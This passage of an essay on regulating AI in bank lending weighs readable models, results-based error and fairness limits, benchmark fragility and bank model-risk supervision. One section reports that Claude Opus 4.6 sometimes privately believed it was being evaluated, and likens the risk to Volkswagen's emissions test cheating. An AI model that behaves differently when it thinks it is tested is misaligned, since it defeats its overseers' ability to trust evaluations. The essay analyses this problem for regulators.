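Two inspectors will count the same number of rules, which gives size one advantage over the measures of faithfulness discussed earlier. But a bank could game the count by combining forty facts into a "stability index" and presenting a scorecard with three lines, so the clause would also have to require that each entry be a plain fact.

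### How much accuracy is lost on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as debts or prior arrests. In her main example, the CORELS algorithm produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules' true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

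This counts against COMPAS but is weaker evidence about machine learning. As Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Her evidence on credit is more relevant to the bank. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model that Rudin helped build won a prize.

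In most broader comparisons, the loss is small, though not always zero. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off in 68,500 runs.

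The largest recent test is by Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*. On 300 datasets, their additive model came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into classes. They also tested the model on a region of the data left out of training, which is a little like a bank lending to a kind of customer it has never had. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading black-box method, although two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage. However, this model includes every pair of factors, so it is the kind with 190 surfaces, and the results are weak evidence about a model that fits on a page.

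The most serious counter-evidence comes from credit. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) used about 300,000 US credit files to compare a linear model with five variables against boosted trees (a large collection of small decision trees) with 518. The simple model predicted repayment considerably worse. The paper also tested a rule that lets the lender keep the complex model under a constraint. Under this rule, the regulator summarises the lender's scores as a weighted sum of five variables and requires the weights to match its own targets. The regulator can choose the variables that best predict repayment or those that best predict who belongs to a minority.

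| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple, five variables | About 3.5 points |
| Complex, constrained on the best predictors of repayment | 0.9 points |
| Complex, constrained on the best predictors of minority status | Close to zero |

So the simple model was both less accurate and less equal than a well-constrained complex one. In the study's theory, a regulator should insist on simplicity only if the difference between its goals and the lender's is harder to describe than the regulator's ideal model. Rudin's supporters could fairly object that a linear formula with five variables is a weak test of simple models, and that an additive model would probably have done better. They could add that a refused applicant learns nothing from a constraint on average weights. But the study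 is a good reason to doubt that simple models are automatically fairer.

Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect good readable models. When data is limited, many models usually predict about equally well. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is plausible for loan defaults, which depend heavily on events after the application. The argument doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model, and Rudin accepts that the search can take a lot of computing and expertise. Billa and colleagues found that methods aimed at very compact models take significantly longer to train.

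### Images, documents and open-ended tasks

The definition of "readable" becomes looser for data that doesn't come in tables. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might identify a sparrow by adding up how closely its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which parts matched, but a neural network still computes the similarities, and nobody could redo that by hand. Rudin lets the definition vary by field, which would be a problem for a regulator, because the rule was appealing for its clear definition.

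No general-purpose language model comes close to meeting the one-page clause. The argument about large sets of good models doesn't help much either, since every capable language model found so far has an enormous number of parameters. The rule would in effect bar these models from making or recommending decisions in the covered uses. The bank's current system would be illegal, but a language model could still do some of the work surrounding the decision.

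The most useful job left for the language model is probably extracting data. It reads the payslips and bank statements and fills in debts, income and time in job, and a scorecard then decides. The language model's mistakes show up as wrong numbers that an applicant can dispute. *Interpretable Medical Diagnostics with Structured Data Extraction by Large Language Models* (2023) tested this arrangement on medical texts. The readable models did very well on two datasets and worst on one about strokes, where the extraction errors were larger. The arrangement also depends on what the language model may extract, because an entry such as "income stability: poor" would move the opaque judgement into the scorecard's inputs.

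A large model can also help build a readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses models trained in advance on broad data to choose which pairs of factors an additive model should include. People can inspect the finished additive model, so they don't need to understand how the large model chose the pairs.

The third job is drafting. Turning the lines of a scorecard into a polite letter seems harmless if someone checks the letter against the scorecard. Summaries are riskier, because an officer who reads an unfavorable summary before deciding a borderline case may be following the language model, even if the model made no recommendation.

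These arrangements would cover most of what the bank needs for ordinary loans. They would not do some things a language model does well, such as considering a letter explaining that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital. A scorecard has no line for that, so a person would have to read the letter.

### Language models built to be easier to read

Some researchers are trying to train language models that would need less explaining. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, an April 2026 survey, sorts this work into five design principles, including aligning parts of a model with human concepts and dividing it into separate modules.

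One of the more ambitious attempts is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text with over 33,000 concepts. They then inserted a layer between the main network and the output, so that the model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, concepts the model learned without labels, and a remainder.

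Suppose the score for the word "refuse" is 8, and all the contributions are positive. "Consumer debt" contributes 3, "short employment" 1.5, unlabelled concepts 2.5 and the remainder 1. Labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for 7/8 of the score, or 0.875, close to the average of 0.876 that Madsen and colleagues report for the real model. But in this invented example the labelled concepts account for only 4.5 of the 8, so a person could describe the sources of little more than half of the score.

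The loss in performance was modest. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller models covering a thousandfold range of computing power, the performance lost by adding the concept layer did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. This is evidence against the idea that making models readable must reduce performance more as they get larger.

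The model would still fail a strict rule. The layer shows which concepts raised the score for "refuse", but the ordinary network beneath it determines which concepts are active, and that network is as hard to read as any other. The labels are uncertain too. A second language model rated how well the words each concept favours match its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues also warn that a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, and they state that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

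A looser rule that required only an exact breakdown of each output into named parts might one day allow such a model. Somebody would then have to test whether the names were right, which would raise the measurement problem again.

### What critics say, and how far the replies go

Critics worry most about lost performance. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin's first proposal largely avoids this objection, because it forbids a black box only where a readable model is equally good. But someone has to decide what counts as equally good, and on which data. For loans this is manageable, since a bank can count defaults. A bigger problem is that a bank that wants to keep its black box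 has an incentive to build a poor scorecard for comparison. Rudin hopes that mandatory reporting of the results would expose careless attempts to criticism. A regulator could also let outsiders try to build a better scorecard, as FICO did.

Another objection is that a company can't easily charge for each prediction when its model is three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and concedes that applying her first proposal too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

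Readable models can also mislead. *No silver bullet* argues that "interpretability" has no rigorous definition and that even readable models need explaining. Suppose a decision tree first splits applicants by whether they have been in the job for a year, then refuses anyone with debts above £15,000 on both branches. A refused applicant's path might read "less than a year in the job, debts above £15,000", which wrongly suggests that waiting a few months would help. Still, anyone who has the whole tree can discover this by following the other branch, which they couldn't do with a language model. The apartment-price experiments described earlier are more worrying, because people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Readability seems to help a validator or lawyer with time to study the model more than it helps an officer with a few minutes per file.

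Rudin also accepts that a small change in the data can produce a very different model that is just as accurate. Two banks might therefore refuse the same applicant for different reasons, with each bank correctly reporting how its scorecard reached the result. Reading a model can show the real reasons for its output, but these may not be the reasons the applicant is a bad risk, if she is one.

Finally, it is unclear where "high stakes" begins. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson contrast high-stakes decisions with online advertising and handwriting recognition, and say that even one error in a high-stakes decision could be too many. That test doesn't settle whether CK's phone contract for €10 a month would count as high-stakes. A legislator can avoid the argument by listing the covered uses, as the EU's AI Act does for its high-risk systems, and a list is at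 least enforceable. But a bank might use an opaque model to choose who sees its advertisements for cheap loans. Although this looks like low-stakes advertising, the people left out may never apply, and so never get a refusal they could challenge.

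## The case for requiring results instead of explanations

The one-page clause would ban the bank's language model however well it performed. A regulator could instead let the bank use any model, readable or not, and hold the bank responsible for the results. Supporters of this approach often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, because patients could tell that it worked. People also trust experienced doctors who can't fully explain how they spotted an illness, if those doctors are usually right.

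Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out the philosophical case before criticising it. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often has no theory of why its treatments work, so it is odd to hold AI to a higher standard. If a readable model misses more diseases than an opaque one, choosing the readable one harms patients. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that most of the problems that explanations are meant to solve can be solved in other ways. A doctor who needs grounds for trusting a model can rely on its record, and a regulator looking for discrimination can check who is approved and refused.

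Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a similar position but expect more from a model than a good test score. Buijsman illustrates this with a model that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Durán and Jongsma would not call it reliable even if it did well on a test, because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality.

Buijsman thinks these arguments share an idea that the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even though it sometimes fails. By the same reasoning, the bank treats a refused applicant justly if it consistently applies a procedure that is usually right.

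In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that law should rely more on validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They would call a language model that tested well "valid-opaque", and the law could allow it subject to outside audits and strict liability. A scorecard that anyone can read but nobody has properly tested would be unsuitable for high-stakes decisions. They don't want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and would still require developers to invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant.

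### Error limits, fairness limits and liability

A performance-based rule for the loan case might read (with invented numbers):

> Each year, the system shall recommend refusing no more than 2 in 100 of the applicants who would have repaid. Approval rates for any two protected groups shall differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The lender shall compensate any applicant it refuses in error, whether or not it was careless.

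This rule gives the bank no credit for effort, whereas a rule about planning and records would. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

The error limit is hard to check because the bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator could make the bank lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, perhaps 1 in 200, and count how many repay. This would cost the bank money, and the results would take years, by which time the supplier may have retired the model.

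The fairness limit can conflict with the error limit. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 90 would repay in one group and 80 in the other. A system that never made a mistake would approve 90 and 80, a 10-point gap that breaks the 3-point limit. To comply, it would have to make seven wrong decisions, by refusing people who would repay or approving people who would default. If all seven were refusals, it would refuse about 4% of the 170 good payers, twice the error limit. It can refuse at most three, so it has to make at least four bad loans. A legislator might well accept these mistakes, and a merit of numerical limits is that they make the trade-off visible.

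Strict liability gives the bank a reason to test beyond the legal minimum, because it must pay for its mistakes even if it was careful. A court has to establish that the refusal was wrong and what the applicant lost, but not why the model recommended it. Strict liability suits car crashes better than loans, because a crash victim knows that something went wrong, while an applicant who receives no reasons may never suspect a mistake.

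### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the bank's validator gives the system *n* test applications and it makes no serious mistakes, such as reading a rent payment as a debt. The real failure rate could still be above zero. If the system fails on a share *p* of applications, the chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

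$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A supplier that claims fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the supplier would need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

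A rule that required 30,000 tests without a failure would also reject some very good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the rule requires, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. The regulator can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and requiring more tests.

The evidence is weaker for minorities. If 5% of the test applications come from one ethnic group, 30,000 tests include only 1,500 from that group. If none of those fail, the bank can conclude only that the group's failure rate is below about 1 in 500. To support the original claim for that group, the bank would need 30,000 tests from that group alone.

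The tests also have to be independent. Running 1,000 applications 30 times each gives 30,000 results, but the repeats mostly measure random variation in the model's answers. If the model always misreads one bank's statements and none of the 1,000 applicants uses that bank, rerunning the same applications won't reveal the problem.

### When the applicants change

The formula bounds the failure rate only for applications like those in the test. Suppose the bank tests its system on employees with regular salaries and finds a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. It then starts lending to self-employed people, whose statements are more complicated, and the system fails on 1 in 50 of their applications. If they make up a tenth of applications, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/50, or about 1 in 490. That is more than twenty times a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

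A change to the bank's instructions, a new model version or a recession could have a similar effect. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel therefore want validation before and after a system goes into use, but they concede that researchers still need to explore how far a system that keeps changing can be validated.

A bank can at least describe the applicants to its lending system, state which kinds of applicant its tests covered and notice when new kinds appear. The supplier of a general-purpose model can't do this for every use its customers find. A drug regulator approves a drug for a stated condition and dose. An equivalent approval for a language model would have to name a use, such as lending, and would therefore cover the lending system rather than the model inside it.

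### Why a benchmark is not a crash test

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that a good score on an AI benchmark, a standard set of test questions, doesn't guarantee good behaviour on even slightly different inputs. Lawmakers tend to treat benchmarks like crash tests for cars, but engineers can use a crash test to draw conclusions about crashes that nobody has staged. If a car protects its passengers at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to protect them at any lower speed, because they know how speed, acceleration and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody has a similar causal theory for language models, because nobody knows which features of the input matter. Interpretability researchers have been looking for much the same theory.

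Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark, in which a model passes by refusing. They wrote each request in 20 ways, keeping the content but varying details such as the wording of the instructions, punctuation or capital letters, and gave every version to 11 models. Another language model judged the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the format, and for one it varied by as much as 20. A supplier could therefore pass or fail a legal threshold because of how the examiner formatted the requests.

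These were fairly small models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and are now old. But Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found related problems in the best current models with *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark published in November. It has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four runs each, their average score fell to 86%.

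If each answer had failed independently, a single-try score of 97% would have produced a consistent score of about 61% (0.97^16). The real figure is higher because failures cluster. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. In most of the groups that a leading model failed, it failed on only one of the four variants, so a validator who tests one version of an application could easily miss the version that fails.

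Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the benchmark doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary work. Individual people got about 91% of the original questions right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try. A supporter of results-based rules could fairly argue that the bank's system only has to do better than a fallible loan officer. However, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters to a bank whose applicants send photographs of their payslips.

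Stanovsky and colleagues make a strong case against using a fixed benchmark to approve a general-purpose model for everything, but their argument seems to go too far if it is applied to testing in general. People used aspirin before they had a causal theory of how it worked. If the bank draws its test cases at random from real applications, the 3/*n* rule holds for similar applications whether or not anyone understands the model. The bank does need a theory to draw conclusions about kinds of applicants it has never seen, or about people trying to fool the system.

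Their alternative sorts applications into two tiers instead of using benchmarks. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would require a human in the loop and audits of what the system does in the real world. Low-risk uses, such as summarising documents, would need only clear warnings to users, like the labels on hazardous household products. The audits also regulate results, but after deployment instead of before it. The bank's system would be hard to place in either tier, because it summarises documents, but its summary of an applicant's bank statements strongly influences a high-risk decision.

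### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the system can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then, so the cars met the standard in the laboratory but exceeded its limits on the road.

A language model could behave differently when tested without any such instruction from its maker. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, Anthropic's researchers found that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without mentioning it. The finding doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. But if a model did behave better when it believed it was being tested, 30,000 tests without a failure would put an upper bound on its failure rate only in situations it took for tests.

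The bank can reduce the risk by testing with real past applications in exactly the format it uses every day, and by auditing a sample of live decisions. This works less well for rare dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, because a regulator doesn't want to wait for live cases. The researchers in this case learned what the model believed only by looking inside it. So even a regulator that cares only about results may need interpretability tools to check whether its tests are valid.

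### The officer between the model and the applicant

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter, and tries to show that this favours explainability. In high-stakes uses, a person usually makes the final decision, so an applicant is affected by the accuracy of that decision rather than the model's accuracy.

In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was 86% accurate. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Other people trust AI too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters assessing job candidates, those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. The better AI seems to have made recruiters careless, since they spent less time on each candidate.

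Explanations might help with both problems by making a recommendation easier to check. In a study of reasoning puzzles, people who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when its accuracy dropped. Explanations also help people correct mistakes later. For example, an applicant may agree with every fact in her file but dispute the conclusion the bank drew from them.

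The weak point is that existing explanation methods mostly fail to improve people's decisions, as in the experiments described earlier. Buijsman acknowledges this and says it happens because the methods don't make people understand the model. That is plausible, but a legislator can't require an explanation that nobody knows how to produce. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite all these difficulties, there is no results-based objection to using it. For now, the argument supports changing what the regulator measures. The rule could set the error limit for the officer and model together, and require the bank to compare their decisions with those of officers working alone.

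Buijsman's own proposal is to change what the model is used for. For example, a health insurer lets an AI system approve straightforward claims, and an employee decides all the others without AI assistance. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can explain it. Similarly, a hospital system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next but doesn't predict whether the patient has sepsis.

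The insurer's arrangement would suit the bank quite well. The model would approve the clear cases, and the officer would decide the rest from the documents, without seeing a recommendation. The arrangement would also ease the measurement problem, because the bank eventually finds out whether the people it approved repay. The officer would still know that the model had not approved the applicant, which might make a refusal more likely. And if the model sent too many applicants from poor districts to the slower route, they would be worse off even if the officers treated them fairly. The regulator should therefore count who gets automatic approvals.

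### A US order built on testing

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a scheme for the most advanced AI models that relies on tests, not explanations. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability in cyber operations. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

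Tests of dangerous abilities are more reliable for showing that a model has an ability than for showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, no one needs a causal theory to know that it can. If it fails, the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The scheme could also miss risks if large developers decline to take part or if the review is too short. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration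 later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

Critics dispute that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for official approval to launch it broadly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the result as a de facto licensing regime. The order's text supports the administration, and Just Security argues that a real permit system would need a statutory basis, which the order doesn't invoke.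 But a developer that has seen a rival lose access to its market probably won't treat the government's next request as optional.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them, but outsiders then can't check whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors. They could check the test without publishing the questions.

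## The case for scaling the demand to the risk, as bank supervisors do

A bank may use one language model both to draft its staff newsletter and to recommend loan refusals. A mistake in the newsletter does almost no harm, so requiring the same tests and explanations for both uses would waste effort. Bank supervisors already deal with this through model risk management, in which banks document, validate, monitor and challenge their models. These steps have to be more rigorous for uses where a model could do more harm. This approach suits general-purpose models fairly well, because the supervisor can set requirements for each use without deciding whether the model as a whole is explainable.

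### How the 2011 US guidance worked

For fifteen years the main US text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. The guidance divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

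A validator checks conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, its data and the evidence for its main assumptions. For a credit scorecard, the validator might ask why a missed payment lowers the score by 15 points, then change the inputs slightly to see whether the score moves as expected.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the scorecard predicts that 30 of 1,000 borrowers will default. If that rate is right and borrowers default independently, the number of defaults will fall between about 19 and 41 in roughly 95% of such groups. If 52 people default, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, and the bank has to look for another.

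Monitoring checks whether the model still suits the bank's customers and the market. The guidance also tells banks to track overrides, cases where staff reject the model's output. If loan officers often override the scorecard, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

This approach depends on "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who have a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to get them fixed. The people who use a model often make poor critics because, as the Federal Reserve and OCC observe, they are less likely to question an output that benefits them.

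The guidance has no separate requirement for explainability, but it often assumes that somebody can explain the model. The Federal Reserve's letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), says that documentation should be detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how it operates. Neither the letter nor the guidance gives a way to check whether those parties understand it. The guidance names six measures of a model's quality, including accuracy, stability and reliability, but none is about how well anyone understands the model.

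This gap hardly matters for a scorecard. The validator of the bank's language model can still compare recommendations with later defaults, monitor changes and count overrides, but can't explain why the model's parameters have the values they do. An opaque model therefore fails mainly on conceptual soundness. The lending system might not even have counted as a model, because the definition covered only methods with quantitative output, and a bank could have argued that a written recommendation isn't a quantity. The guidance called for rigorous controls on such systems too.

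The 2011 text also covered cases where a bank could not carry out the necessary validation, for example because it had too little data. The bank had to record this, tell users and senior managers, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls.

### Why opaque models attract the strictest demands

In a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines of this kind from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US to examine how they apply to newer AI. Only a couple mention explainability, but many others imply it through expectations that directors understand models well enough to challenge them, or that developers document a model's theory and logic.

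Read strictly, such provisions require a bank to explain how a model arrived at an outcome, which nobody can fully do for a large language model. Some countries also require an independent validator, who may get little help from a supplier that wants to protect its secrets. Some guidelines set out a process for changes to a model without making clear what counts as a change when a model updates itself as new data arrives.

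Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch supervisors on a rule that models used to calculate a bank's capital must produce "plausible and intuitive" results. An AI model's estimate may be better than the traditional one but counterintuitive, and so could conflict with the rule.

The system of risk ratings makes all this harder. Banks typically rate a model on how much depends on it, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are, and how it could affect customers. Suppose a bank scores each factor from 1 to 3 and puts any model with a total of 10 or more in its top tier (the scores are invented):

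| Factor | Scorecard for loans | Language model for loans | Language model for newsletters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance to the business | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect on customers | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The two lending models make recommendations about the same people, but only the language model reaches the top tier, where the bank has to explain it most thoroughly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic that explainability matters most for the models that lack it. Simply adding the invented scores is also flawed, because it gives the newsletter writer the same rating as a scorecard that decides who gets a loan.

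A supervisor has good reason to look hardest at a model that nobody understands, but looking harder doesn't produce an explanation. The bank has to drop the model, document it with weak explanations, or use it only where little is at stake. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the opacity of language models may confine them to low-risk activities. Google, which sells AI services to banks and so has a financial interest in the matter, argued in a white paper on the older US guidance that using AI should not by itself put a model in a high-risk tier. It wanted supervisors to rely primarily on testing outcomes.

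### Tiers, challengers and waivers

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose to keep tying explanation requirements to risk while giving banks some flexibility. They start from the position that a bank making decisions in critical activities should use an inherently explainable model, or at least apply informative explanation techniques to a black box. Because one technique may not be enough, they suggest requiring several. The lender might rerun the model with different debts to write the applicant's letter, and use SHAP to show the validator which factors matter across thousands of files. But the bank would then have more explanations to choose from, so a rule would have to require it to keep the results that disagree.

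Banks would set an acceptable level of explainability for each use of a model. They would set the highest levels for decisions they must justify to customers or supervisors and for decisions where errors are expensive. Their validation reports would record how they had met the level set for each use.

A bank would also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one. It could run a simpler "challenger" on the same cases and show how much better the complex model performs, including on inputs very different from the usual ones. This is close to Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes where a readable model does equally well, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues start from a requirement to explain and allow exceptions based on performance.

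That exception is a waiver for models that fall short of the explainability standard but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. A total ban, they argue, could stop banks from using tools that manage risk well and serve customers better. The waiver would apply only if the gap in explainability was limited, and the supervisor would take the riskiness of the use into account. The bank would have to accept safeguards in return:

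- frequent tests of stability and repeatability, some of them by third parties;
- continuous monitoring of the model's output;
- stronger data controls and human oversight;
- automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it turns out to be flawed.

Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold are a special case, because a mistake there can weaken the whole bank. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing opaque models only for some kinds of risk, or applying a stricter output floor. The floor is a crude safeguard, but it limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own model, even if nobody understands that model.

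### A waiver for the loan system

Suppose the lender applies for a waiver. It takes 20,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default, and has a scorecard and the language model each choose 16,000 to approve. The scorecard's choices include 520 of the defaulters and the language model's include 430. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The two systems agree about most people, so the validator looks at the defaulters on whom they disagree. The language model alone rejected 190 of them, and the scorecard alone rejected 100. If the systems were equally good at spotting defaulters, each number would be close to 145, and chance would hardly ever produce a split this uneven. The language model therefore seems clearly better at spotting defaulters, at least among people like those the bank has lent to before, since the test can't cover the people it turned away.

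The paper's call for different inputs matters a good deal here. Suppose 2,000 of the loans went to self-employed people, and the language model approved 70 of them who defaulted, while the scorecard approved 64. The language model has not been shown to do better for this group, so a careful supervisor would limit the waiver to employees and keep the scorecard for the self-employed.

The condition that the gap in explainability be limited is much harder to apply. The bank can rerun an application with different facts to find out which changes would turn a refusal into an approval. It can't explain why the model gives those facts the weight it does, or rule out that the applicant's district also affects the result. Nobody has a measure that would show whether this gap is small or large. The waiver was meant to avoid the need for such a measure, but this condition brings back that need, so the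 supervisor has to judge the size of the gap. Given the paper's doubts about language models outside low-risk activities, a supervisor could reasonably refuse the waiver. The bank's chances would be better if the model only extracted figures from the documents and the scorecard made the recommendation.

If the supervisor agrees, the bank can test stability simply by running 1,000 applications 20 times each. It finds that 940 get the same recommendation every time, while chance can decide the recommendation for the other 60. In live use, the bank could run each application several times and pass any with mixed results to an officer, with no recommendation attached. An outside tester would repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

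The bank could set the circuit breaker's thresholds from the system's normal refusal rate. Suppose the system handles 500 applications a week and normally recommends refusing 20%, or 100. If cases are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 9. If the bank halted the system whenever weekly refusals rose above 127 or fell below 73, three standard deviations either way, it would expect a false alarm only once in several years.

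This would catch a sudden breakdown but miss a narrower fault. If 25 of the weekly applications come from one district, and a new model version doubles that district's weekly refusals from 5 to 10, total refusals rise from 100 to 105, well inside the limits. Over 13 weeks, the district would have about 130 refusals instead of the expected 65, which is above the limit of about 87 that the same method would set. The bank would notice this only if it counted refusals by district.

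Human oversight is probably the weakest of the safeguards, because people in experiments still followed bad advice when they were given explanations. Preparing to stop using the model is easier than it sounds, because the bank already has the scorecard it built as a challenger. If the bank keeps that scorecard up to date, it can switch to it the same day.

### How strict other supervisors are

The guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared in September 2025 differ most over models that a bank gets from somebody else:

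| Supervisor | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve and OCC | Banks may rely more on sensitivity tests and comparisons with other models |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency | Banks may have to validate with the best information available |
| Central Bank of the UAE | A third-party model that the firm doesn't fully understand is unfit for purpose |

The UAE's rule is the strictest. Taken literally, it would bar rented language models from every use the standards cover, since even their makers don't fully understand them. But the rule doesn't make clear how to test for full understanding. A bank could claim to understand a model fully because it knows what the model is for and how often it fails, and the supervisor would have no measure with which to dispute the claim.

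The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats poor explainability as one factor that makes a model complex. It also expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and explain them to users. Under Canada's guideline, then still a draft, validators were to make sure that the people concerned could understand a model. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looked more deeply at explainability when a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors. In those cases it examined what drives the model's results and how the model behaves under different conditions, both of which a bank can study without looking inside it.

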